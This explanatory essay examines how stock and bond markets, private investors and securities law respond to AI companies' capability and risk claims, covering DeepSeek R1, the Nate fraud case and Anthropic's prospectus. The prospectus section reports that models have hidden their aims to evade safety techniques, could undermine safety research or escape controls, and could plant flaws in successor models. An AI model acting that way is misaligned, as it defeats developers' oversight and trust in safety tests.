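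The results depend heavily on which releases a study includes. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added many open-weight models and found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around their releases, about as much as they fell around closed ones. When Björkegren pooled the two kinds, the effect was close to zero. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell mainly around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference of this kind.

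A developer therefore cannot cite the bond market as proof that investors believe its forecasts of rapid growth, and a sceptic cannot cite falling yields as proof that investors dismiss its warnings. In the same study, the shares that might influence executives reacted little. The S&P 500 and the shares of the chip designer Nvidia mostly moved no more around these releases than around random dates. This is compatible with Borri and colleagues' results, because gains at some companies and losses at others can cancel out in an index.

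### DeepSeek's cost claim and the fall in Nvidia's shares

The AI claim with the best-known market reaction was about cost. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model about as good at mathematics and science as OpenAI's o1. Investors learned that DeepSeek had apparently trained it for a small fraction of what US companies were spending. If that was true, the industry might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed.

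*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares this episode with the July 2026 release of Kimi K3 by Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing prices compared | January 24 and 27, 2025 | July 15 and 17, 2026 |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| US semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
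| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No data | −35.1% |

These are raw price changes, and Taboga warns against treating them as the effect of the models. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also lowering their valuations of chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Other news could have made the falls larger or smaller, so the models' effects could be smaller or larger than these figures.

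If Nvidia normally moves 2% for every 1% move in the S&P 500, the index's 1.5% fall in both periods would explain a 3% fall in Nvidia each time. That leaves an abnormal fall of 14% for R1 but only 1.6% for Kimi K3. The 2% assumption is crude, partly because Nvidia is a large part of the index. R1 would still show an abnormal fall under any reasonable assumption, but Kimi K3 might not.

If DeepSeek's cost claim caused Nvidia's shares to fall, it took a month to do so. DeepSeek published its figure of $5.576 million on December 27, 2024, in a technical report on the base model for R1. The shares fell after figures on R1's popularity and analyses by outsiders had circulated. Investors seem to have reacted when they started to take the claim seriously, not when DeepSeek made it. An event study that looked only at R1's release day and the day after would have missed the fall.

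DeepSeek's figure covered the training of the base model. It left out earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers change or remove one part of a design to see what it contributes. Those experiments also need chips, so the figure understated the computing used to develop the model. It also left out the later training that turned the base model into R1. A peer-reviewed account in September 2025 put the computing cost of reinforcement learning, the main part of that training, at about $294,000.

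DeepSeek disclosed in its report that its $5.576 million training cost excluded research and experiments, but readers could still be misled if they compared it with a US company's whole budget. A fairer comparison is with the Stanford AI Index's estimates of training costs, about $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Those are outsiders' estimates, however, while DeepSeek reported its own cost. Taboga notes that later analyses cast doubt on DeepSeek's claims, but the public record does not settle whether DeepSeek deliberately understated its cost.

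Investors could check other parts of DeepSeek's story. The company charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Companies can sell below cost to win customers, but anyone could download R1 and measure what it cost to run. Because R1's low running cost could be checked, investors may have found DeepSeek's stated training cost more credible, even though nobody outside the company could verify it.

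The fall in Nvidia's shares did not show that investors had judged the consequences correctly. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025, and a year later its quarterly revenue had reached $82 billion. Cheaper models led people to use AI more, and newer kinds of model needed more computing for each task.

Moonshot made no comparable cost claim for Kimi K3. Running a standard set of tests on it cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is not a dramatic saving. Shares in its Chinese rivals fell the most. One of them, Zhipu, had made GLM-5.2, the highest-scoring open-weight model until then. Alibaba and Tencent also develop AI models but earn most of their money elsewhere, and their shares barely moved. Taboga concludes that investors saw Kimi K3 as one more strong supplier at existing prices, but this is an interpretation, because the unrelated news could also have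 affected share prices.

Moonshot also had an incentive to present Kimi K3 favourably. Within days of the model's release, the company was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, or 100 times its annual recurring revenue. But outside testers at Artificial Analysis confirmed that the model ranked near the top.

### When one company's launch lowers another's shares

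On January 30, 2026, Anthropic released plugins that adapted its workplace assistant, Claude Cowork, to fields such as law and finance. The following Tuesday, shares of the data and services company Thomson Reuters and the legal website LegalZoom each fell more than 15%, according to *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026). Shares of RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, and the financial-data company FactSet fell more than 10%. Most of the affected companies recovered part of their losses the next day.

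News organisations disagreed about the cause. Zahn reported that the plugins had set off the falls, while Axios blamed a $1 trillion software sell-off on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and dated it to January. Journalists have to explain a market fall within hours, so their explanations are weak evidence of which claim investors were responding to.

Analysts also disagreed about whether the threat was real. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush did not expect the new tool to make large companies leave their existing suppliers, and Ed Yardeni of Yardeni Research thought it was too soon to tell how useful the plugins would be. If Ives was right, investors marked down these companies for something they imagined the plugins could do. Anthropic had little reason to correct them, since an exaggerated view of its product cost other companies' shareholders money and may have helped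 its own sales.

The companies whose shares fell could dispute the threat, but investors would give a denial little weight because any threatened company would make one. They could announce AI products of their own, which might reassure investors but would tempt the companies to exaggerate what the products do. Such exaggeration is a form of AI washing, and the SEC has already punished companies for it. Publishing customer renewal rates would be more convincing, because auditors can check them and a company that was losing customers could not match them.

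### Valuations that depend on future profits

Claims about future growth affect a company's share price more when investors already expect fast growth. Suppose investors want a return of 8% a year from a company that pays out all its profits. If they expect profits to grow by 3% a year for ever, they will pay 1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03), or 20 times next year's profit. Raising their forecast to 4% lifts this to 25 times, a gain of 25%. If they instead expect growth of 5%, raising the forecast to 6% lifts the price from about 33 to 50 times profit, a gain of 50%. Executives at the faster-growing company therefore have more to gain from persuading investors to raise their forecasts, but its share price also falls by a larger percentage if investors lower them.

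By late November 2026, share prices had fallen sharply because investors worried about the prospects of AI companies, according to *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. On November 26, the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that share valuations still looked high on some measures despite the falls, and that they depended heavily on technology companies earning the profits investors expected from AI. The newspaper reports that the Bank also found AI financing increasingly complex, circular and opaque. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's chips, and trouble at one company can then spread quickly to others.

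Much of the money is borrowed. The Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. A company that has to keep borrowing has a strong reason to sound confident about its progress, because doubts would raise its interest costs and lower its share price.

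### Whether executives change what they say

The evidence that share prices react to AI news is fairly good, but none of these studies examined executives' pay, what executives privately knew or how they worded their claims. Kothari and colleagues came closer by finding that managers on average delay bad news, but they studied ordinary listed companies and did not show that share-based pay was the reason. Stein's model of inflated results is a theory, not evidence of what AI companies did.

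Executives may also learn little from the market. Investors took a week to react to R1, and many releases coincide with other news. A developer without listed shares has no daily share price and must judge investors' reactions from its fundraising.

A direct test would compare what a company claimed shortly before its executives could sell shares with what it claimed at other times, then check both against its internal results to see whether the evidence had strengthened as much as the claims. Bolder claims before a sale would not be enough to show shading, because a company may choose to sell shares when it really has good news.

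Developers can shade a claim by choosing when to make it. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong tendency for developers to release models on particular weekdays or close to central bank meetings, major economic announcements or technology conferences. This makes crude timing around scheduled market news less likely, though they did not compare release dates with share sales or executives' pay.

Developers may pay more attention to one another. A few days after Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it in the Artificial Analysis rankings. Some commentators suspect that US companies keep finished models in reserve to respond to rival releases, but Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this. Holding back a model would be an ordinary business decision unless the company told investors, while holding it back, that it had nothing better.

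## Raising money: pitches to private investors and the stock-market prospectus

Most AI companies have no listed shares, so they raise money by pitching to private investors, and the public seldom sees what they claim. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must publish a prospectus, and buyers can sue the company over errors in it. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its stock-market debut, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its prospectus, published on October 26, 2026, warned that advanced AI might endanger humanity.

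### Why private investors check so little

US law lets a company sell shares privately to investment funds and wealthy people without registering the sale with the SEC, on the assumption that these buyers can protect themselves by asking for accounts, testing the product and negotiating written guarantees. But they don't have to do any of this, and when several funds want a place in the same funding round, the one that asks the most questions may lose its place.

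Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 20 start-ups. One will return $50 million and the rest nothing, so the fund makes a profit of $30 million. If it insisted on inspecting technical records before investing, perhaps one founder in ten would take money from a less demanding investor. Losing those founders would cost the fund a tenth of its profit on average, or $3 million. Each fraud it caught would save it at most $1 million, so the inspections would pay for themselves only if at least four of the 20 start-ups were frauds. Even a sensible investor may therefore check lightly, and fear of missing the one big winner makes the checks lighter still.

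Private investors can still sue for fraud, but they can collect only if the defendant has money left. Under the main federal rule, Rule 10b-5, they have to prove that the seller knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

### Nate and the hidden workers

Albert Saniger founded Nate, an online shopping company, around 2018. A customer who found a pair of sneakers on any shopping site could press one button, and Nate's app would supposedly use AI to choose the size, enter the address and card details, and complete the purchase. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Saniger with fraud and the SEC sued him. He has pleaded not guilty, and the following account is what the authorities allege.

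The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger told investors Nate could complete purchases "without human intervention", except in a few "edge cases". The SEC (2025) alleges that during the first fundraising round, between spring 2019 and April 2020, he told one investor that the app automated more than 90% of purchases. The true figure was effectively zero, because hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre were placing the orders by hand.

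Nate did have some AI. Saniger had bought the technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. Start-ups often do a job by hand while they build software for it, and this is legal if investors know. Saniger could have told them that Nate was trying to automate shopping, but that would have been a much weaker pitch.

Investors could try the app, but a purchase made by a worker in the Philippines looks the same on a customer's phone as one made by software. Saniger allegedly took precautions anyway. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the SEC alleges that engineers stood by during demonstrations to complete the test purchases. *The First Real Test*, a memo from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, adds that Nate gave investors' orders priority so they would go through smoothly.

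Nate tracked its real automation rate on an internal dashboard. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard and told employees to keep the rate secret, sometimes calling it a "trade secret". An investor could have responded by offering to sign a confidentiality agreement, or by asking what Nate paid its contractors, since payments to hundreds of workers should have shown up in the accounts.

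In autumn 2021, as the holiday season approached, Saniger had engineers build simple automated programs to help the workers. He had earlier told investors that Nate did not use such programs, and had dismissed competitors' versions as "dumb bots".

Saniger raised more than $40 million in all and sold about $3 million of personal shares to an investor in June 2021, according to FX News Group's *SEC goes after Nate CEO*. A year later, a news report questioned whether the app really used AI. Saniger then failed to raise another round, and Nate dissolved in January 2023. Its investors, whose own checks had not stopped them from investing, lost almost all their money.

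Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each carrying a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC is also seeking a fine, the return of any gains and a ban on serving as a company officer or director. The civil case moved slowly because the SEC had to serve the papers in Spain. Saniger is free on a $250,000 bond, and the criminal court set a status conference for November 5, 2026. Quinn Emanuel describe this as the first AI disclosure case to head towards trial instead of a settlement. A verdict may not clarify much about milder exaggeration, because the alleged gap between what Saniger claimed and what Nate could do is so wide.

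The same memo describes earlier cases from other industries. The blood-testing company Theranos raised more than $700 million for an analyser that, according to the SEC, could run only a few of the promised tests. The former chief executive of Stimwave, a medical-device company, allegedly raised about $41 million for a nerve stimulator with a component that was just a piece of plastic. These cases show that private investors can miss even blatant falsehoods, but not how often founders exaggerate, because cases usually reach the authorities only when the deception is extreme and the company has failed.

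### What changes when a company sells shares to the public

A company's prospectus is part of its registration statement. Once the SEC declares that statement effective, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets anyone who bought the shares sue if the document misstated a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. Buyers can also sue if the company left out a material fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them, so it can be liable even for an honest mistake.

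Buyers can also sue the directors, the executives who signed the document and the banks that sold the shares. These defendants can escape liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, so they have reason to have lawyers question every sentence.

Claims over a false statement in a prospectus can be very large. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026) and raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). If investors discovered a false statement in the prospectus and the price halved, those who had bought in the offering could claim up to $41.50 a share. The total would be about $41 billion, roughly 40,000 times the largest fine for a single violation of California's SB 53. Anthropic could reduce this amount by proving that something else had caused part of the fall.

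This liability discourages overstating capability and understating risk, but does little to discourage the reverse. If a company leaves out a danger that later materialises, its shares fall and the buyers sue. Exaggerating a danger usually leaves nobody with a loss to sue over, because the shares are more likely to rise when people learn the truth. A lawyer drafting the risk factors, the part of a prospectus that lists what could harm the investment, therefore has a strong incentive to list more of them.

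Companies going public also have less legal protection for their forecasts. In 1995 Congress shielded listed companies from many private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they included meaningful warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings (IPOs). A company selling shares to the public for the first time has to rely on an older principle, developed by the courts, that a forecast may not be misleading if the same document specifically warns of what could make it wrong. Listing a risk in the prospectus therefore gives the company a defence if investors sue over it.

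That defence has a limit, because a warning can mislead if it presents a past event as a mere possibility. In 2023 a US appeals court let investors sue Facebook on this ground. They alleged that the company had warned in its annual report that others might misuse its users' data when it already knew this had happened.

SEC staff read drafts and ask for changes, but they do not test the product. Anthropic submitted a first draft confidentially months before the public saw one. The cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

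The threat of liability doesn't always deter companies from making unsupported claims about AI to investors. In its IPO documents, the advertising company Kubient said its AI software prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had analysed no actual data to support this. Its chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

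### What Anthropic wrote about danger

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages (28%) in Anthropic's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX, which also develops AI and went public in June 2026, used 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most 15%. Length is a poor measure of candour, because Anthropic has more to list, including an unusual ownership structure and a running dispute with the Pentagon. Much of its section covers ordinary matters such as competition, regulation and keeping key staff.

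What Anthropic wrote about dangerous AI matters more than how many pages it devoted to risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quote the main passages. The table separates what Anthropic admitted as fact from what it presented as possible.

| Subject | What Anthropic stated as fact | What it presented as possible |
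|---|---|---|
| Extinction | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns | Advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Weapons | Its most capable models "have demonstrated" relevant abilities | These could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons |
| Safeguards | They "are incomplete", and people have got around them | They may fail again |
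| Loss of oversight | Its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research | Misaligned models could undermine that work or escape its controls |
| Testing | Models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims | Its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" |

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. If such a model helped build its successor, it could plant flaws in the successor's training, and the company might not notice because it increasingly relies on models to check the work. The admission about testing also bears on other claims, because if models can hide their aims, good results on alignment tests are weaker evidence of safety, including Anthropic's own published results. Before the shares went on sale, Anthropic amended what it had written about accelerating research.

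Anthropic also told investors that it might be unable to insure itself against a catastrophe, because the losses could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate." *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company has also given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses however large they are. Insurance had not fully covered the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a far smaller loss than a catastrophe would bring. Shareholders would bear any uninsured loss, up to the full value of their shares.

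Anthropic's prospectus lists as a risk factor that the company's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A frank blog post about a dangerous ability could help a victim prove that the company knew of the danger. The same disclosure in the prospectus helps protect the company from shareholder lawsuits. Anthropic's lawyers therefore have a reason to want full disclosure in the prospectus and restraint everywhere else.

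### Safety as a reason to buy

Anthropic also used safety to sell the shares. On the cover page it describes its governance structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of the board.

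The founders' letter presents the company's mission as helping the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising its caution, and thinks that AI's enormous risk and potential together are in some ways its main selling point. If businesses pay more for a model they trust, safety spending can raise profits, but this doesn't establish whether warnings themselves attract customers.

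Anthropic also warned that additional safety testing could weaken its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The two statements are compatible, since caution can win customers and still delay a product. Together they also protect the company from complaints, whether caution helps or hurts its business.

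Anthropic discloses on the cover page that its seven founders control a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to ordinary shareholders. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that, with the employees' support, they can overrule the trust. A reader who saw only the description of the trust's independent trustees would overestimate their power.

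Anthropic also made grand claims about capability, predicting that AI would transform the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did. It could safely do so because buyers would struggle to disprove such a broad opinion about the future. A benchmark score or an automation rate like Nate's is much easier to disprove.

### Frank disclosure or careful understatement

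There is a good case that Anthropic was unusually frank. Companies rarely tell prospective shareholders that their product might help someone build a weapon or that people have already beaten their safeguards. These admissions also concern the present, where vague warnings offer little protection. The State of AI had argued a few weeks earlier that Anthropic could talk about existential risk with little consequence until it had to put its views in a document signed by its officers and directors. Anthropic could have dropped the subject at that point but didn't. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research whom Ortutay interviewed, praised the US rules for making companies spell out such risks clearly.

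Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic downplayed the danger "quite a lot". Mowshowitz argues that, to sound as much like a normal company as possible, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Investors were therefore funding a process that Anthropic warned might outrun its safeguards.

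Critics of the wording are right about extinction. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", which suggests that some employees are worried. Its senior staff had been much blunter. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the decade and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

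This comes close to shading, because the sentence in the prospectus is true but weaker than what the company's leaders say they believe. Some facts count against calling it deception: the leaders' estimates are personal judgements rather than test results, a company may have no single view to report, and the estimates were already public. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) covered the argument among Anthropic's staff more than six weeks before the filing, and raised the question of how the lawyers would word the risk. The criticism is less fair on weapons and safeguards, because Anthropic wrote plainly about what its models can do and where its protections have failed.

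The filing's length weakens even its plainest warnings. The risk factors run to 69,800 words, which would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. Mowshowitz calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate that no one will read. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), and people investing their own savings are probably the least likely to finish the filing. A short summary of the risks, ranked by severity, would serve them better, but it might leave out a risk that a court later considers important.

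Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing treats job losses, rogue agents and catastrophe only as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti, a business school dean, compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks compiled in collaboration with Oxfam. Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once in passing and did not mention the loss of professional skills. Chakravorti suggests a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to set out the harm to everyone else.

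Anthropic did not break the rules by leaving this out, because securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors. A harm that never costs the company anything may not be material, however badly it hurts other people. The comparison is also a little unfair to Anthropic, since some of Chakravorti's examples did not involve its products, including a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm and Kenyan workers who labelled toxic content. The argument is stronger for a public benefit corporation, which must report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's reports describe its efforts more than their results.

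The warnings did not scare buyers away. Anthropic priced its shares above the expected range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. They closed 17% higher on their first day, although US share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors may have doubted the warnings or already known about them. Even a buyer who believed AI might kill everyone had little reason to choose a different share, since that outcome would make every investment worthless.

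## Do warnings of danger help sell AI?

The warnings may even have appealed to Anthropic's buyers, because a technology that could destroy humanity must be very powerful. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, the communication professor Serazio (2026) jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". Serazio accepts that the danger may be real and thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

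*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists other ways talk of extinction could benefit AI companies. Such talk can give their executives more influence over new rules, which they may use against rivals, and can draw attention away from present problems such as copyright and surveillance.

An unsupported warning shouldn't impress careful investors for long. Suppose 20 models in 100 are exceptionally powerful, and developers warn about 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Sixteen powerful models and 16 ordinary ones then carry warnings, so a model with a warning has a 50% chance of being powerful, compared with 20% for models overall. But if warnings bring in money, developers of ordinary models will copy them. Once they also warn 80% of the time, investors learn nothing from a warning. A warning then works as advertising only if the audience is credulous or the developer backs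 it up, for example with an outside test.

### Who makes the charge, and what they have at stake

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defines it as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" about a technology. Vinsel was writing about critics who believe a company's boasts and object only to the result. AI companies are an odder case because they make the boasts and also raise the objections themselves.

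Most of the other prominent accusers have businesses to protect. According to Futurism, in 2023 Yann LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to serve the companies it covers. LeCun worked for Meta at the time, and The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* points out that the company relied on open models that strict rules might have restricted. Andrew Ng, who runs an AI education company and invests in AI start-ups, said the same year that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models.

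Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that people predicting the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but added "I don't know what their motives are". *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) notes that Nvidia supplies the chips for much of the AI boom, so a slowdown would reduce its sales. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) found that Western developers of the most advanced models favoured outside oversight, while supporters of open-weight models were much less keen. Each group's position suited its business, but this does not prove that either was insincere.

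The argument about rivals is partly right. A $10 million testing requirement would take about 0.02% of a company's $47 billion annual revenue, but 10% of a start-up's $100 million. Lawmakers can avoid this disparity by exempting small companies, as California largely did in SB 53, which Anthropic supported. Exemptions by size don't help a large developer of open-weight models, though, because its users can remove whatever safeguards the law requires.

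The evidence is better on whether warnings distract people from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hoes and Gilardi exposed people to stories about existential risk. Participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. Legislators might still behave differently, since they have time for only a few bills a year.

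The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the warnings "doom trolling" and wants AI companies to explain the benefits and drawbacks of their tools as other consumer businesses do. But if a company's staff believe the danger is real, leaving it out would also be misleading.

### GPT-2 and the first model "too dangerous" to release

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit with no major product, described GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of text. It held back the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news, impersonation and spam, and published a version less than a tenth of the size. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

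Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing the work. Without the full model, outsiders could not check whether its typical output matched the quality of the published samples.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, two computer science graduates from Brown University had published their own copy, built with about $50,000 worth of computing, so the restriction delayed public access by about six months. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the full model's articles an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version.

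OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 itself therefore look exaggerated, though nobody knows what an immediate release would have led to. The company was right, however, about the kind of misuse to expect. Since 2024, it has reported several covert propaganda campaigns that used its later, much stronger models to write posts.

Five months after the announcement, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The publicity may have helped, but OpenAI had already set up a for-profit arm to raise money for computing, and Microsoft's own engineers could judge its research. OpenAI wasn't selling the model, so it lost no sales by holding it back, and the decision is weak evidence of whether the company was sincere.

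### What outsiders found when they tested Mythos

Ng's education company likened Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019. Its newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the launch as coming "right out of OpenAI's early playbook". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had co-authored OpenAI's GPT-2 paper.

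This time, outsiders could check the claim quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The institute also tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

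Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, and the result is consistent with any rate from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten.

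LeCun called the "Mythos drama" "BS from self-delusion", according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. This accusation differs from regulatory capture because deluded people believe what they say. LeCun was responding to the security company Aisle, which claimed that smaller, cheaper models could replicate much of Anthropic's analysis. Finding a flaw is harder than repeating the analysis once Anthropic has described the flaw. But if Aisle was even partly right, attackers already had some of these abilities, and withholding Mythos protected people less than the announcement suggested.

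Anthropic later used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 6,202 serious flaws, but that number is the model's own estimate. The UK tests are stronger evidence because a government body designed and scored them.

### How the restriction affected demand and share prices

Restricting access to Mythos probably made it more desirable. Fortune (2026) reported that many excluded businesses and governments were "begging for access" to protect their own systems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has long warned about AI's dangers, objected that private individuals should not decide the fate of everyone else's infrastructure, and he saw the danger as a reason to take that decision away from Anthropic.

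OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the launch of Anthropic's Mythos "incredible marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared it to building a bomb and then selling a shelter for $100 million, but conceded that some safety concerns were legitimate. The $100 million was actually the most that Anthropic would give away in free credits, though that was less than a day's revenue at the rate the company reported in May.

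Software shares fell on April 9, two days after the announcement. Palantir, ServiceNow and Intuit each lost 6% to 8%, and a large fund of software shares lost about 4% while the wider market rose, according to Tech Newsday's *Software stocks fall as Anthropic unveils latest AI model* (2026). The fund had already lost about a quarter of its value that year, so the announcement may have caused only part of the fall. Investors also worried that AI agents able to write and secure code would replace software subscriptions, so the shares might have fallen just as far if Anthropic had launched the same model without mentioning danger.

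Two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasts this with the company's earlier position that no existing safeguards were good enough. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release such models once it had better safeguards, and Fable 5 handed sensitive cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Both facts count against the cynical reading that the restriction was the start of a launch campaign.

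### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

AI companies did not invent the fear of AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described machines that improve themselves in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) says that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google in 2023 mainly to be free to criticise it. The paper adds that many of the academics and politicians who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI did not share the motives that company executives might have had.

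These people make it unlikely that the idea is merely a sales tactic, but their example doesn't explain why a company repeats it at a particular moment. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) similarly dismisses the suspicion that Elon Musk's warnings are a commercial ploy, on the grounds that he gave $10 million to AI safety two years before anyone made the accusation. The donation is decent evidence that he was concerned early, but his companies now sell AI, and he could be sincere and still choose to speak when it is profitable.

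Warnings from employees who resign are harder to dismiss as marketing. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone and that "this is not a marketing stunt". Leaving just before a huge share sale may have cost Coxon a lot of money, depending on which shares Coxon had already earned.

### Whether warnings caused Anthropic's troubles

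Warnings are less likely to be mere advertising if they bring a company trouble as well as customers. Anthropic has had trouble with the US government, which blacklisted it in March 2026 and restricted its newest models in June. Those actions left it, in the words of Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "too dangerous for the government's own use" and too dangerous for foreigners.

The March dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude without limits. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that in August a federal court ruled the Pentagon's designation unlawful retaliation. Anthropic lost money because it restricted what its customers could do, which is good evidence that it will sometimes give up money for a principle, but not that its warnings about AI cost it money.

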